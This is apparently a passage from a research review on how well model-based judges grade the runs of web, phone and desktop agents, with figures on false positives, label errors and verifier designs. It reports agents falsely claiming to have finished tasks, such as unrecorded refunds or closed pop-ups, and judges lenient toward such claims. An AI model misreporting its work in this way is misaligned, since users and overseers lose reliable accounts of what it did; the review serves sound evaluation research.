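With the older models, both judges accepted a large share of failed runs. Replacing the backbone with GPT-5.2 greatly reduced false positives, but both judges then rejected about half of the successful in-house runs. On the Browserbase runs, the change halved the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate and raised its false-negative rate by only six points.

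The rates in the table imply that about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o accepted about 15 of those along with about 53 failures, so its precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, was about 22%. With GPT-5.2 it accepted about 14 successes and 25 failures, for a precision of 36%.

Judges of phone agents did better on a larger collection. Wang and colleagues gathered 931 runs from four agents across 68 Android apps and had two to four graduate students label each run. They tested 30 judges, combining six methods with five backbones, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The set contains 492 successes and 439 failures, so readers can calculate false-positive rates from the published precision and recall.

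The most accurate judge, which received up to 48 screenshots from each run together with the actions, accepted about 15% of the failed runs. The others ranged from about 6% to 40%. The strictest judge rejected 36% of successful runs, while the most lenient rejected fewer than 2%, the same trade-off as on the web. One method uses only the last screenshot and a text list of its elements, much like the judge that Sun and colleagues tested on AndroidWorld. With Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted about 17% of failures, close to the 15.4% they measured. The two tests used different tasks and different kinds of label, so the agreement is some reassurance that neither figure is a fluke.

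In 2025, Lù and colleagues reported that none of 12 judges reached 70% precision on runs from five web benchmarks. These judges used models that are now old, and they worked from the agent's actions and reasoning, in most cases with the final screenshot or a text version of the final page. Their precision is lower than in the phone results, but the two aren't directly comparable because precision depends on how often agents succeed, and these agents seldom did. Rosset and colleagues reported that people had labelled 356 of the 1,302 runs in the collection (27%) as successes. If that share also holds for the runs used to score the judges, the judge with the highest precision (69.8%) accepted about 14% of failures, and the worst about 28%.

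Even the 14% may make that judge look better than it is. In 663 of the 946 failures, the agent ran out of steps before it chose to stop, and a run cut off in the middle presumably seldom looks finished. If the judge rejected all of those, it accepted about 45% of the failures in which the agent stopped by itself. The real figure for such runs is probably between 14% and 45%. These runs matter more here because an agent that stops early reports that it is done.

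### Evidence in the judges' favour

Rosset and colleagues report that when the WebVoyager judge's designers first validated it with GPT-4V, it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks. Its kappa of 0.70 matched the agreement between human annotators. On a different set of runs, from Browserbase, the GPT-4o version was right only 48% of the time.

Part of the difference arises because a lenient judge is more accurate when more of the runs succeed. A judge that accepts 60% of failures and rejects 12% of successes has an accuracy of about 48% when one run in six succeeds. The same error rates would give 64% if half the runs succeeded and 78% if four in five did. The original agreement figure can be correct and still be a poor guide to how the judge treats a weak agent's failures.

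Newer models have also raised the scores. Sun and colleagues report results on OSReward, a collection of 1,019 runs with human labels. A simple judge that reads the last five screenshots in a single call was 89.7% accurate with Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.5% accurate with GPT-5.5. On a subset of 284 hard runs, accuracy fell to 69.7% and 67.3%. Balanced accuracy was about the same, while a judge that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

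Excluding the hard runs from the full set leaves 735 runs, on which accuracy is about 97% and 98%. Gemini 3 Flash, which got only 57% of the hard runs right, also reached about 98% on the rest. Judges of this kind therefore seem close to reliable on about three quarters of the collection, and have not improved there because they have little room to. Nearly all their errors are in the hard quarter. If the collectors chose those runs partly because earlier judges had misjudged them, some of this contrast comes from that selection. But a user can learn little from the easy runs about how the judge handles a convincing failure.

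A judge can also keep false positives rare by being strict, at least for failures that a careful reader can see in the recording. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built accepted only 1% of failed in-house runs and 8% of failed Browserbase runs, although it rejected nearly a third of the successes.

### What can people see when they label a run?

That qualification matters because most of the people who supplied these labels worked from the recording. Wang and colleagues' annotators, for example, reviewed the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. If a recording doesn't show whether a file was saved, an annotator can't tell from it.

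In the previous section's invented example, 40 spreadsheet runs ended with the same correctly edited sheet on screen, 10 of them unsaved, and another 60 failed visibly. Annotators working from the recordings would probably accept all 40 and count only 60 failures. A judge that made the same decisions would have a measured false-positive rate of zero, even though it accepted 10 of the 70 actual failures, or 14%.

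Labels of this kind can show that a judge overlooked evidence, but they largely miss failures whose evidence is unrecorded or invisible. How much this matters depends on the tasks. Wang and colleagues found that AndroidWorld's own checking program agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of the 205 AndroidWorld runs in their collection, so the two disagreed on about 11. Some of those may be failures that the annotators could not see, and others are probably mistakes by the program. Unless the annotators and the program missed the same failures, hidden state misled the annotators on at most about 5% of these runs. The share could be higher in desktop software, where more of the result is stored in files.

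The six experts who labelled runs for Lù and colleagues could also consult the page's accessibility tree and the web environment itself when the screenshots were not enough. This helps with questions such as which product was cheapest, but it is less clear that they could recover the exact state in which an agent had left a site.

People also overlook things that are in the recording. Rosset and colleagues had the Browserbase annotators judge each run in two stages. The annotators first saw only the task, the recording and an unscored list of criteria. They then saw the verdict and scores from the verifier Rosset and colleagues had built, and said whether they agreed. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%). They changed 31 of these from success to failure, which matched the verifier's verdict. Only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier.

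The reported agreement rates imply that this reduced the share of runs whose reference label was "successful" from about 28% to about 16%, or from around 30 runs to around 17.

One possible reason is that the verifier pointed out real mistakes. One annotator admitted giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result. The verifier pointed out a cheaper car that was still visible in the filtered list. Anyone can confirm a mistake like that by checking the screenshot.

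The annotators may also have deferred to the verifier, since it is hard to hold on to a quick first impression after reading a detailed argument against it. If the explanations had only settled the facts, the two annotators on each run should have agreed much more often afterward, but their agreement rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%. Both effects probably occurred, and we cannot separate them using the published figures.

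If the second set of labels is right, people accepted about 13 of 89 failed runs on their first look, a false-positive rate of about 15%, compared with 60% and 40% for the two judges with their original models. First-look labels, which most studies use, are therefore probably too generous. The false-positive rates for the Browserbase runs in the table above are based on the second set.

Rosset and colleagues looked for the same leniency in the collection that Lù and colleagues had built. One of their experts re-examined 30 runs that people had labelled as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop, but it chose one with a screenshot from a phone. Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 27%. In this report's terms, it is the share of accepted runs that failed, so the original annotators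 had a precision of about 73%. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 30 runs and one reviewer. If this rate held for the whole collection, the best judge's precision would drop from about 70% to about 51%.

### When the state check is wrong

A program that reads the machine's state avoids these problems, but only if it looks in the right place and accepts every valid result. Wei and colleagues tested their own checks on 450 easy practice tasks. They had a model judge each run from its recording and final state, then compared its verdicts with the results of the checks. The two disagreed about at least one requirement in 159 runs. They attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checks and the other 83 to failures by the agent, where the model had presumably been too lenient.

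One of the faulty checks was for a task in the photo program darktable. The agent successfully imported three pictures, gave them star ratings and attached a tag. The checking program looked for the tag definitions in the wrong database file, and its query failed because the table was missing. It treated this error as a negative result and marked four of ten requirements as unmet. A check that reports its own errors separately, as in OS-Omni, could have avoided this false negative.

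Wei and colleagues had a model repair the checks, and it fixed 68 of the 76 errors. On the 120 runs with human labels, the checks' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The 113 matches reported above therefore come from the repaired checks. Before the repair, the checks agreed with people only about six percentage points more often than the judge did. The procedure also finds an error only when the model and the check disagree, so it would miss a bad run that both accepted.

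The official rules in the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied err mainly by rejecting successful runs. They accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, a lower share than any of the 12 judges. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected it because it required the park's name and nothing else. The rules' precision was 83.8%, and assuming again that 27% of the runs succeeded, they accepted only about 4% of failed runs.

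Access to the machine does not guarantee a good check either. Sun and colleagues had a model write a checking program for every task in their three environments, with full access to the device. These programs accepted 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, 25.9% on OSWorld and 21.7% on ScienceBoard. The judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%, so the programs were hardly better at rejecting failures. Sun and colleagues note that a program written without first inspecting the application can query the wrong place.

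They also audited the benchmark's official labels. Their verifier contradicted the label in 81 of 814 recorded runs. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing the label or the verifier's verdict. It agreed with the verifier in 51 cases and with the label in 20, and was undecided on 10. A second model, working under the same rules, reached a decision in 51 cases and agreed with the verifier in 34 of them.

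These results suggest, but don't prove, that many official labels are wrong. The adjudicating model received the instruction, the agent's actions and reasoning, and up to ten screenshots, so it had the same limits as any judge working from a recording. It can identify cases where a rule rejected a good answer, but it cannot rule out that the official evaluator had found an unsaved file.

Sun and colleagues' verifier could inspect the machine in the live OSWorld runs. It accepted 28 runs that the official evaluator had failed. The researchers attribute about 18 of these disagreements to mistakes by the evaluator.

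### Which rates hold up?

In the cases that these studies document, official checks usually go wrong by failing good work. This makes judges look worse than they are, because a judge that correctly accepts such a run gets a false positive for it. The effect is easy to write down:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − m) × f + m × r

Here f is the judge's real false-positive rate, m is the share of labelled failures that were really successes, and r is the share of those mislabelled runs that the judge accepts.

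On OSWorld, 18 of the 201 runs labelled as failures (about 9%) were apparently successes. The judge accepted 75% of correctly labelled successes. If it accepted the mislabelled ones at the same rate, its actual false-positive rate was about 23%, not the measured 27.9%. Whatever share of the mislabelled ones it accepted, the actual rate lies between 21% and 31%.

The 18 come only from runs that the verifier accepted, and the official evaluator may have failed other good runs. But to bring the judge's real rate down to 10%, with r still at 75%, about 55 of the 201 failures would have to be mislabelled, three times as many as Sun and colleagues found. On ScienceBoard, about 38 of the 129 failures would have to be mislabelled.

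We can do a similar calculation for the Browserbase runs. If we use the labels people gave before they saw the verifier's verdict, about 13 of the 89 failures become successes. The judges' rates then depend on how many of those 13 they had accepted. For the phone runs, the worry is instead that people accepted failures they could not see. In the worst case, the 5.4% disagreement on AndroidWorld consists entirely of such failures, and the same rate applies to the whole collection.

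| Judge and runs | Reported rate | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only, OSWorld (Sun and colleagues) | 28% | 21–31% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, Browserbase (Rosset and colleagues) | 60% | 53–70% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2, Browserbase | 28% | 16–33% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, Browserbase | 40% | 30–47% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2, Browserbase | 26% | 13–30% |
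| Most accurate phone judge (Wang and colleagues) | 15% | 15–24% |

For the web judges, the lower ends of the ranges seem more likely if we trust the first labels, since runs that people found convincing probably convinced the judges too. Even so, both judges with their original models accepted at least 30% of failures under either set of labels. The figures for GPT-5.2 are much less certain because they depend on so few runs that relabelling a handful moves the rate by several points.

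The labels behind the table can miss some hidden failures. The web labels come from people who read recordings, so a booking that a server silently refused would count as a success in both stages of labelling. The OSWorld labels come from programs that may save an agent's open file before checking it, so an unsaved edit can count as a success. In either case, a judge that accepts the run is scored as correct.

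## Why do judges accept runs that look competent?

Judges sometimes pass a failed run even though the recording shows that the agent went wrong, so hidden state cannot explain every failure they accept. Ordinary agent runs are poor material for studying this mistake because some of their failures leave no evidence on screen, and many others are so obvious that nearly any judge would reject them. In 2026, researchers avoided this problem by producing convincing failures on purpose.

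### A polished run of the wrong task

In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators carried out the tasks instead of AI agents. Each annotator wrote two closely related instructions, A and B, which differed in some requirement that matters for success, then performed both tasks in the same applications while software recorded the screenshots and actions. The recording of A should count as a success when paired with instruction A, but as a failure when paired with instruction B, because the person did a different task. Such a failure contains no loops, error pages or half-filled forms that might reveal it.

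This produced 850 recordings with a median length of 121 steps, on Windows, macOS and Linux. Reviewers confirmed that all 850 swapped combinations violated their instruction. They kept 523 of the matching combinations and dropped the other 327 because they could not settle whether the recording met its own instruction. Even careful human reviewers found it easier to establish that a run had failed than that it had fully succeeded.

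The annotators sorted the swapped runs by the kind of damage done. In a *critical mistake* (273 runs), the agent doesn't achieve the main goal and the user has to start again. In a *bad side effect* (232 runs), the agent achieves the goal, but an action nobody requested causes cost, risk or cleanup. In a *misunderstanding* (339 runs), the agent gets a detail or constraint wrong without causing outside harm, so a short correction is enough. Six runs have no type.

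In a 115-step recording in the drawing program Inkscape and the image editor GIMP, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent. The person made a critical mistake by drawing a pentagon, but then recoloured and exported the design as requested, and the result looks like a finished logo. The pentagon is visible from early in the recording to the end, so a judge only has to compare it with the word "triangular" in the instruction to catch the mistake.

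One recording, which uses the project-planning tool Trello and the chat program Slack, contains a bad side effect. The workflow looks complete, but it ends with a message in the organisation-wide #all-staff channel, which is the wrong channel for the instruction paired with the recording. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Judges had particular trouble with bad side effects. GPT-5.5 rejected the run and named the right type for 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings, but for only 24% of bad side effects. Part of that gap may come from runs that it rejected but labelled as the wrong type.

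Lù and colleagues also tested whether the swapped runs look less competent than the valid ones. They removed the instruction and asked Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, whether each run had succeeded. It labeled 246 of 251 valid runs and all 273 swapped runs successful, about 99% overall. Nothing in the recordings themselves marks one group as worse, so a judge can separate them only by comparing each recording with the request. The result also suggests that this model defaults to "success" when it has no request to check against, even though the question then has no answer.

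Restoring the instruction but showing only the final screenshot, without the list of actions, did not help. The model accepted 41% of the valid runs and 43% of the swapped ones. When it had the instruction and the actions but no screenshots, it accepted 82% of the valid runs and 66% of the swapped ones.

### Telling good runs from bad

Lù and colleagues set aside a small development set and divided the rest of the collection into a hard part and an easier part. Three open models each judged every run eight times, and a run went into the hard part if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. The table covers the hard part, which has 227 valid and 301 swapped runs. Each judge received the instruction and the whole run in a single request.

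| Judge | Valid runs accepted | Swapped runs accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 38.5% | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 15.3% | 54.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.2% | 50.5% | 40.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 95.2% | 56.1% | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 19.3% | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% | 52.8% | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% | 42.9% | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.8% | 57.5% | 7.3 |
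| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 44.5% | 51.5% | −7.0 |

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was right about 95.2% of the valid runs but only 43.9% of the swapped ones. GPT-5.5 looks much safer because it accepted only 19.3% of the swapped runs, but it also rejected nearly half of the valid ones. The differences in the last column are almost the same, 39 and 37 points. GPT-5.5 was the stricter judge in this test, but it was no better at telling the two kinds of run apart. (Some of these models did better and others worse when they could use tools to choose which screenshots to open.)

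The rate at which a judge accepts bad runs therefore depends on both how readily it accepts any run and how well it notices problems. A more suspicious prompt can lower this rate without making the judge better at noticing problems.

Some of these errors may come from illegible screenshots rather than leniency. To fit long runs into one request, Lù and colleagues shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, and for some models they merged four screenshots into one image. A judge may have missed a channel name because the text was illegible.

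The hard part also overstates the error rates. On the easier part, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B had a balanced accuracy of 92.7%. Across both parts, it accepted between 23% and 31% of the swapped runs, compared with 56% on the hard part alone. About 49% of the valid runs ended up in the hard part, compared with 40% of the swapped ones, so the three models that did the sorting were not simply accepting every run.

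*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separates suspicion from detection more strictly. It uses a simulated customer-support desk that works in text, without screenshots. A script handles refund requests by a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, then refund or escalate, and reply. These runs are correct by construction. A program then changes one thing in a run and replays it, so every faulty run has a correct original. In one type of fault, the refund goes out without the eligibility check. The simulated payment system allows this, as a real one might, and the customer gets the same message as in the original run.

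The test set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types leave the reply unchanged, and on these the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. Mohammadi calls this share recall, which here is measured over faulty runs rather than successful ones.

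Someone reading those figures might conclude that the judge catches up to three quarters of certain faults. It cannot catch any of them, since it receives exactly the same text for the faulty run as for its clean original. To expose this, Mohammadi uses *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For these four types, Δ is zero. The judge tended to flag certain kinds of reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 requests for orders that had already been refunded, but none of the other 50. Two types of fault can occur only where a refund is due, and those had the highest recall because the judge often flagged replies about refunds anyway. When Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that serves the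 model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

The last column of the AgentHorizon table is an unpaired version of the same quantity. It is the difference between two averages, so a difference in the mix of tasks could distort it. Mohammadi avoids this problem by comparing each faulty run with the run it came from.

Breaking down recall by severity doesn't solve the problem, because recall still overstates how well the judge catches serious faults. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others, but these figures fall to 39 and 5 points after subtracting the rates at which it flagged the clean originals. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest recall, 99%, because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its Δ was slightly below zero.

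The 14-billion-parameter model did much better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then kept every step but asked only whether the reply gave reason to report a fault, and Δ on the same 200 faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still flagged every refund that was unauthorised or skipped the eligibility check, but it passed 44 of the 50 runs in which the agent had fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. It had the same evidence in both conditions, so it passed those runs because the question had changed.

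These results come from one simulated desk and two small models, and the injected faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make themselves. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests at the desk, and a rule-based program found faults in 13 of them, all early stops. When told to check each step, the same model flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had injected. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved. The injected failures were easier to catch than the natural ones, though 13 cases is a small sample.

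### What do judges overlook?

To find out why judges go wrong on phone tasks, Wang and colleagues collected the runs in their set of 931 that at least four of five existing judging methods misjudged. They did this separately with GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the backbone, then read the judges' reasoning and assigned each case a cause. Two raters agreed on the cause in 29 of the 30 cases they both classified.

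| Cause | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed runs accepted** | **18** | **71** |
| Screen resembles the goal | 8 | 17 |
| Only part of the task done | 5 | 27 |
| Constraint missed | 5 | 27 |
| **Successful runs rejected** | **30** | **7** |
| Reliance on the last frame | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar form of success | 9 | 4 |
| Change not visible | 7 | 1 |
| No confirmation of a step that is hard to undo | 2 | 1 |

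In one run, the user wanted to know the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on August 31. The recording shows a results page with the right cities, date and class, which the judges mistook for a completed task even though the agent never identified the cheapest flight.

When the task was to find the *nearest* parking lot, judges accepted a run in which the agent opened one of the map results without checking whether it was the closest. They also accepted a run in the note-taking app Markor because the editor showed the right file name and text, although the agent had never saved the note and the file did not exist. According to Wang and colleagues, the app showed that the note was an unsaved draft, so a judge can miss an unsaved edit even when the evidence is on screen.

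In each of these runs, the judge could find everything the instruction mentioned somewhere on the screen, such as a flight list, a parking lot or a note. The judge can easily confirm that these things are present, but checking words like "nearest" and "cheapest" requires looking for something that would prove the run wrong, such as a closer lot further down the list. The pentagon and Slack message cases are similar, since a logo and a status update are both on the screen.

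*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in web shopping. An agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searches for it, clicks the first result and adds it to the cart, without sorting the list or completing the checkout. The judge passes the run and writes reasoning that excuses the missing steps. In a more extreme case, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's recording supported.

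The judge's standard can also shift to fit the run. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model writes a rubric and scores the run in a single call, it tends to create criteria that match what the agent did. Their verifier therefore writes the rubric from the task alone.

The table lists reliance on the last frame only as a cause of wrong rejections. One agent created the required subfolder on a phone and then navigated elsewhere, so the final screenshot showed a different location. The table does not cover the opposite error, in which a judge accepts a failed run although an earlier frame would have exposed the mistake. The run with the closer park, described earlier, was such a case.

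### When the agent's word counts as evidence

Many judges also read what the agent writes, and agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 text-based customer service runs from the τ²-bench benchmark. The benchmark's programs had marked 1,730 as failures. In 616 of those (36%), the agent claimed in its closing message to have done something, such as processing a refund, that the records did not show.

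Advani then tested whether five models could tell these runs from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the benchmark's full specification of the correct result. Judges rated runs with confident completion phrases in their text 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a "completed" scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the runs had succeeded. Removing the closing message or giving the judge a checklist did not raise any judge's AUROC above 0.65.

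A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on labelled runs, reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The text evidently contained signals that the judges weren't using, or were taking as evidence of the opposite outcome.

Withholding the agent's prose may lead a judge to use another shortcut. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, Advani gave the judges only the list of commands an agent had sent to the apps. The judges had to distinguish agents that wrongly reported success from agents that admitted failure. They tended to treat longer, more complex lists as evidence of success, and their best AUROC was 0.54.

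Andrade and colleagues showed their judges the screenshots and actions from web and desktop runs but left out the text the agent had written. The judges still accepted between 22% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model. Judges are therefore often lenient even when they don't see an agent's claim to have finished, though such a claim can make them more lenient.

Such claims do the most harm when the judge has no independent evidence and trusts the agent's account, as the WebVoyager judge does. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown et al., 2025) found that agents running on DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, consistently misled users about having closed pop-up banners that the model could not see. A judge that trusted the agent's message would accept the claim unless a screenshot contradicted it.

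Even so, the agent's text is often useful. Anupam and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare pairs of runs on 25 tasks and choose the better one. It agreed with the original users 79% of the time when it read only the text of each run, 68% when it also saw an animation of the screen, and 48% when it saw only the animation. The difference between 79% and 68% is about three tasks, so it's weak evidence that the animation made GPT-4o's choices worse, but the text clearly improved them.

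In one fault on Mohammadi's test desk, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented sentence to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when no step involves a subscription. The step-checking judge went through the six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported no fault with a confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences tested, the judge caught one, an apology that mentions a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. When it missed the fault, it had checked the steps against the procedure but not the reply against the steps. In 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it.

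### Are judges lenient in general?

Andrade and colleagues think judges are biased towards approval, which they call *agreement bias*. They tested 14 model configurations on about 1,300 web and desktop runs, and all 14 were more accurate on successes than on failures. Gemini 2.5 Lite recognised 96% of successes but only 34% of failures, while GPT-5 recognised 86% of successes and 78% of failures. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be partly responsible, because it can teach a model to confuse what is true with what pleases people, but they did not test this.

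The answers available to the judge could also affect how many failures it caught. Andrade and colleagues normally let the judge answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and counted "partial success" as a failure. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer only "success" or "failure", the share of failed web runs that it caught fell from 47% to 36%. On desktop runs the share hardly changed, at 63% and 61%. Taking a majority vote over eight answers made almost no difference, because the model was about as likely to accept a failed web run as to reject it, and often repeated the same wrong verdict.

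The phone results do not support a general bias towards approval. With GPT-5-mini, nearly all methods rejected the same 30 successful runs and accepted the same 18 failed ones. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, nearly all methods rejected 7 successful runs and accepted 71 failed ones. Of the 18 failures accepted with GPT-5-mini, 17 were also among the 71 accepted with Qwen. Those 17 are probably hard for almost any judge that works from the recording, while the other 54 accepted with Qwen depended on the choice of model.

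The same split appears in the full results of Wang and colleagues. Calculated as in the previous section, the share of failed runs accepted was between 20% and 40% for the six Qwen judges and between 6% and 15% for the six GPT-5-mini judges. With the same method, adapted from the SPA-Bench benchmark, Qwen accepted 40% of failures and rejected 2% of successes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8% of failures and rejected 22% of successes.

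The judging method matters as well. GPT-5-mini rejected fewer than 5% of successful runs with the SPA-Bench method, which shows it every screenshot, and 38% with a method that shows it only the last one. Some of that difference comes from missing evidence rather than strictness, but Mohammadi's experiment changed only the question, not the evidence, and the judge's verdicts still changed. Leniency is therefore best understood as a property of a model and prompt together. This fits the web results in the previous section, where a newer backbone made judges much stricter.

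Andrade and colleagues may have found leniency everywhere partly because most of the models they chose date from 2025 or earlier. Their tasks and prompt also differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so nobody can tell from these two studies how much each factor contributes.

AgentHorizon's acceptance rates do not estimate how often judges accept ordinary agent failures. Lù and colleagues point out that their swapped runs are near-misses, while real agents also crash, get stuck in loops or drift away from the task. The swapped runs better represent failures where the agent stops by itself and reports that it has finished, but nobody has measured what share of those failures are near-misses. Andrade and colleagues found that the bias was more severe when a stronger agent produced the run, presumably because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

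## How much can a better judge get out of the same screenshots?

A judge can't use evidence that the screenshots lack, but many of the failures that judges accept, like the pentagon in the triangular logo, are visible to anyone who looks in the right place. A judge that always noticed visible failures would be very useful, because it could score a task in almost any software from an instruction and a set of images.

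### How close can a judge come to a person?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, report one of the best results for a judge that works from recordings. They divided 305 long desktop tasks into about nine subgoals each, and the agent has to finish each subgoal before starting the next. For every step in a recording of each task, annotators marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then answered the same questions from the whole recording, sometimes hundreds of screenshots, sent in a single request.

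The model agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases. A second person who independently labelled the recordings agreed with the annotators in 95.6%. Judging the collection with the model cost about $250, while the human labels took more than 5,000 hours.

The gap is probably wider for whole runs, because one mistaken subgoal can change the verdict. If errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal of an average task right in about 57% of runs (0.941^9.2), and the second person would do so in about 66%. Errors probably cluster in the same difficult runs, so both real figures should be higher.

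The judge was much worse at noticing that a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu option did not exist. Annotators considered the current subgoal impossible 15.3% of the time, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.7% for the same model without any reasoning before its answer. Longer reasoning therefore made the judge less likely to call a subgoal impossible, although it improved the judge's verdicts on completion.

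All these labels come from people who looked at the recordings, so they have the blind spot for hidden state described earlier.

### A judge built from many small steps

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier divides the job among dozens of model calls. It first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, from the instruction alone. They attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

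Early rubrics often contained requirements the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 of 9 points and failed, but without those three criteria it scored 5 of 6 and passed.

The criteria also have to be independent, so that an agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. An agent that had to look up the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but kept the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth. The verifier drops conditional criteria, such as the price of a window seat if a direct flight exists, when the condition does not hold.

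Next, a model rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion. In one run, the agent had to find a magazine's top-rated face wash and buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the two Amazon criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for progress with the purchase. The verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion (up to five in a typical run), breaking ties in favor of later ones. WebJudge keeps at most five for the entire run, so evidence for one requirement can displace evidence for another.

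The verifier scores the rubric first from the text of the agent's actions alone, then again with the screenshots, after further calls have extracted the evidence from the chosen ones. Rosset and colleagues score it twice because a model that sees the screenshots may inadvertently supply support for a claim the agent made without any basis. A difference between the two scores flags a claim for closer inspection. The verifier caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

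The verifier also rejects answers based on an incomplete search. If an agent names the highest-ranked ice hockey team in a conference after viewing only one of its two divisions, the verifier marks the run as failed.

A separate pass looks for actions that nobody requested, because a rubric written in advance cannot list them all. It found that an agent asked to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor had also put the sensor in the shopping cart. The verifier then returns a process score and a separate outcome verdict, and can repeat the final steps and take a majority vote. Without those repeats, a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needs about 65 model calls.

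### Does the gain come from the method or the model?

Running on GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier had the low false-positive rates reported earlier (1% and 8%), but it rejected 32% of successful in-house runs and 31% of successful Browserbase runs. Rosset and colleagues argue that its improvement over older judges comes from its design rather than the newer model, because moving the older judges to GPT-5.2 mostly reduced their false positives while increasing their false negatives.

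They also ran the Universal Verifier on older models, which allows a fuller test. The table shows results on the in-house runs, with balanced accuracy calculated from the rounded error rates.

| Backbone | Judge | False positives | False negatives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager judge | 45% | 24% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 76% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 72.5% |
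| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager judge | 10% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0% | 28% | 86% |

(The last row differs slightly from the 1% and 32% above, which are averages over three runs.)

On each backbone, the Universal Verifier made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the older judges. Greater strictness alone would have reduced false positives but increased false negatives, so the design does help. But the very low false-positive rate also required a strong backbone, since the same design accepted 36% of failures with GPT-4o. Among the five newest backbones tested, from o3 to GPT-5.4, balanced accuracy stayed between 84% and 87%, and the models differed mainly in their balance of false positives and false negatives.

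The in-house results probably make the verifier look somewhat better than it is, because the first author refined the prompts on those 140 runs over three weeks and 32 experiments. The Browserbase runs are a fairer test. The verifier rejected 31% of successes there, but that figure depends on labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdict. Against the labels they gave before seeing it, the verifier rejected 62% of successes. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because the first labels were too generous and the later ones may partly reflect deference to the verifier.

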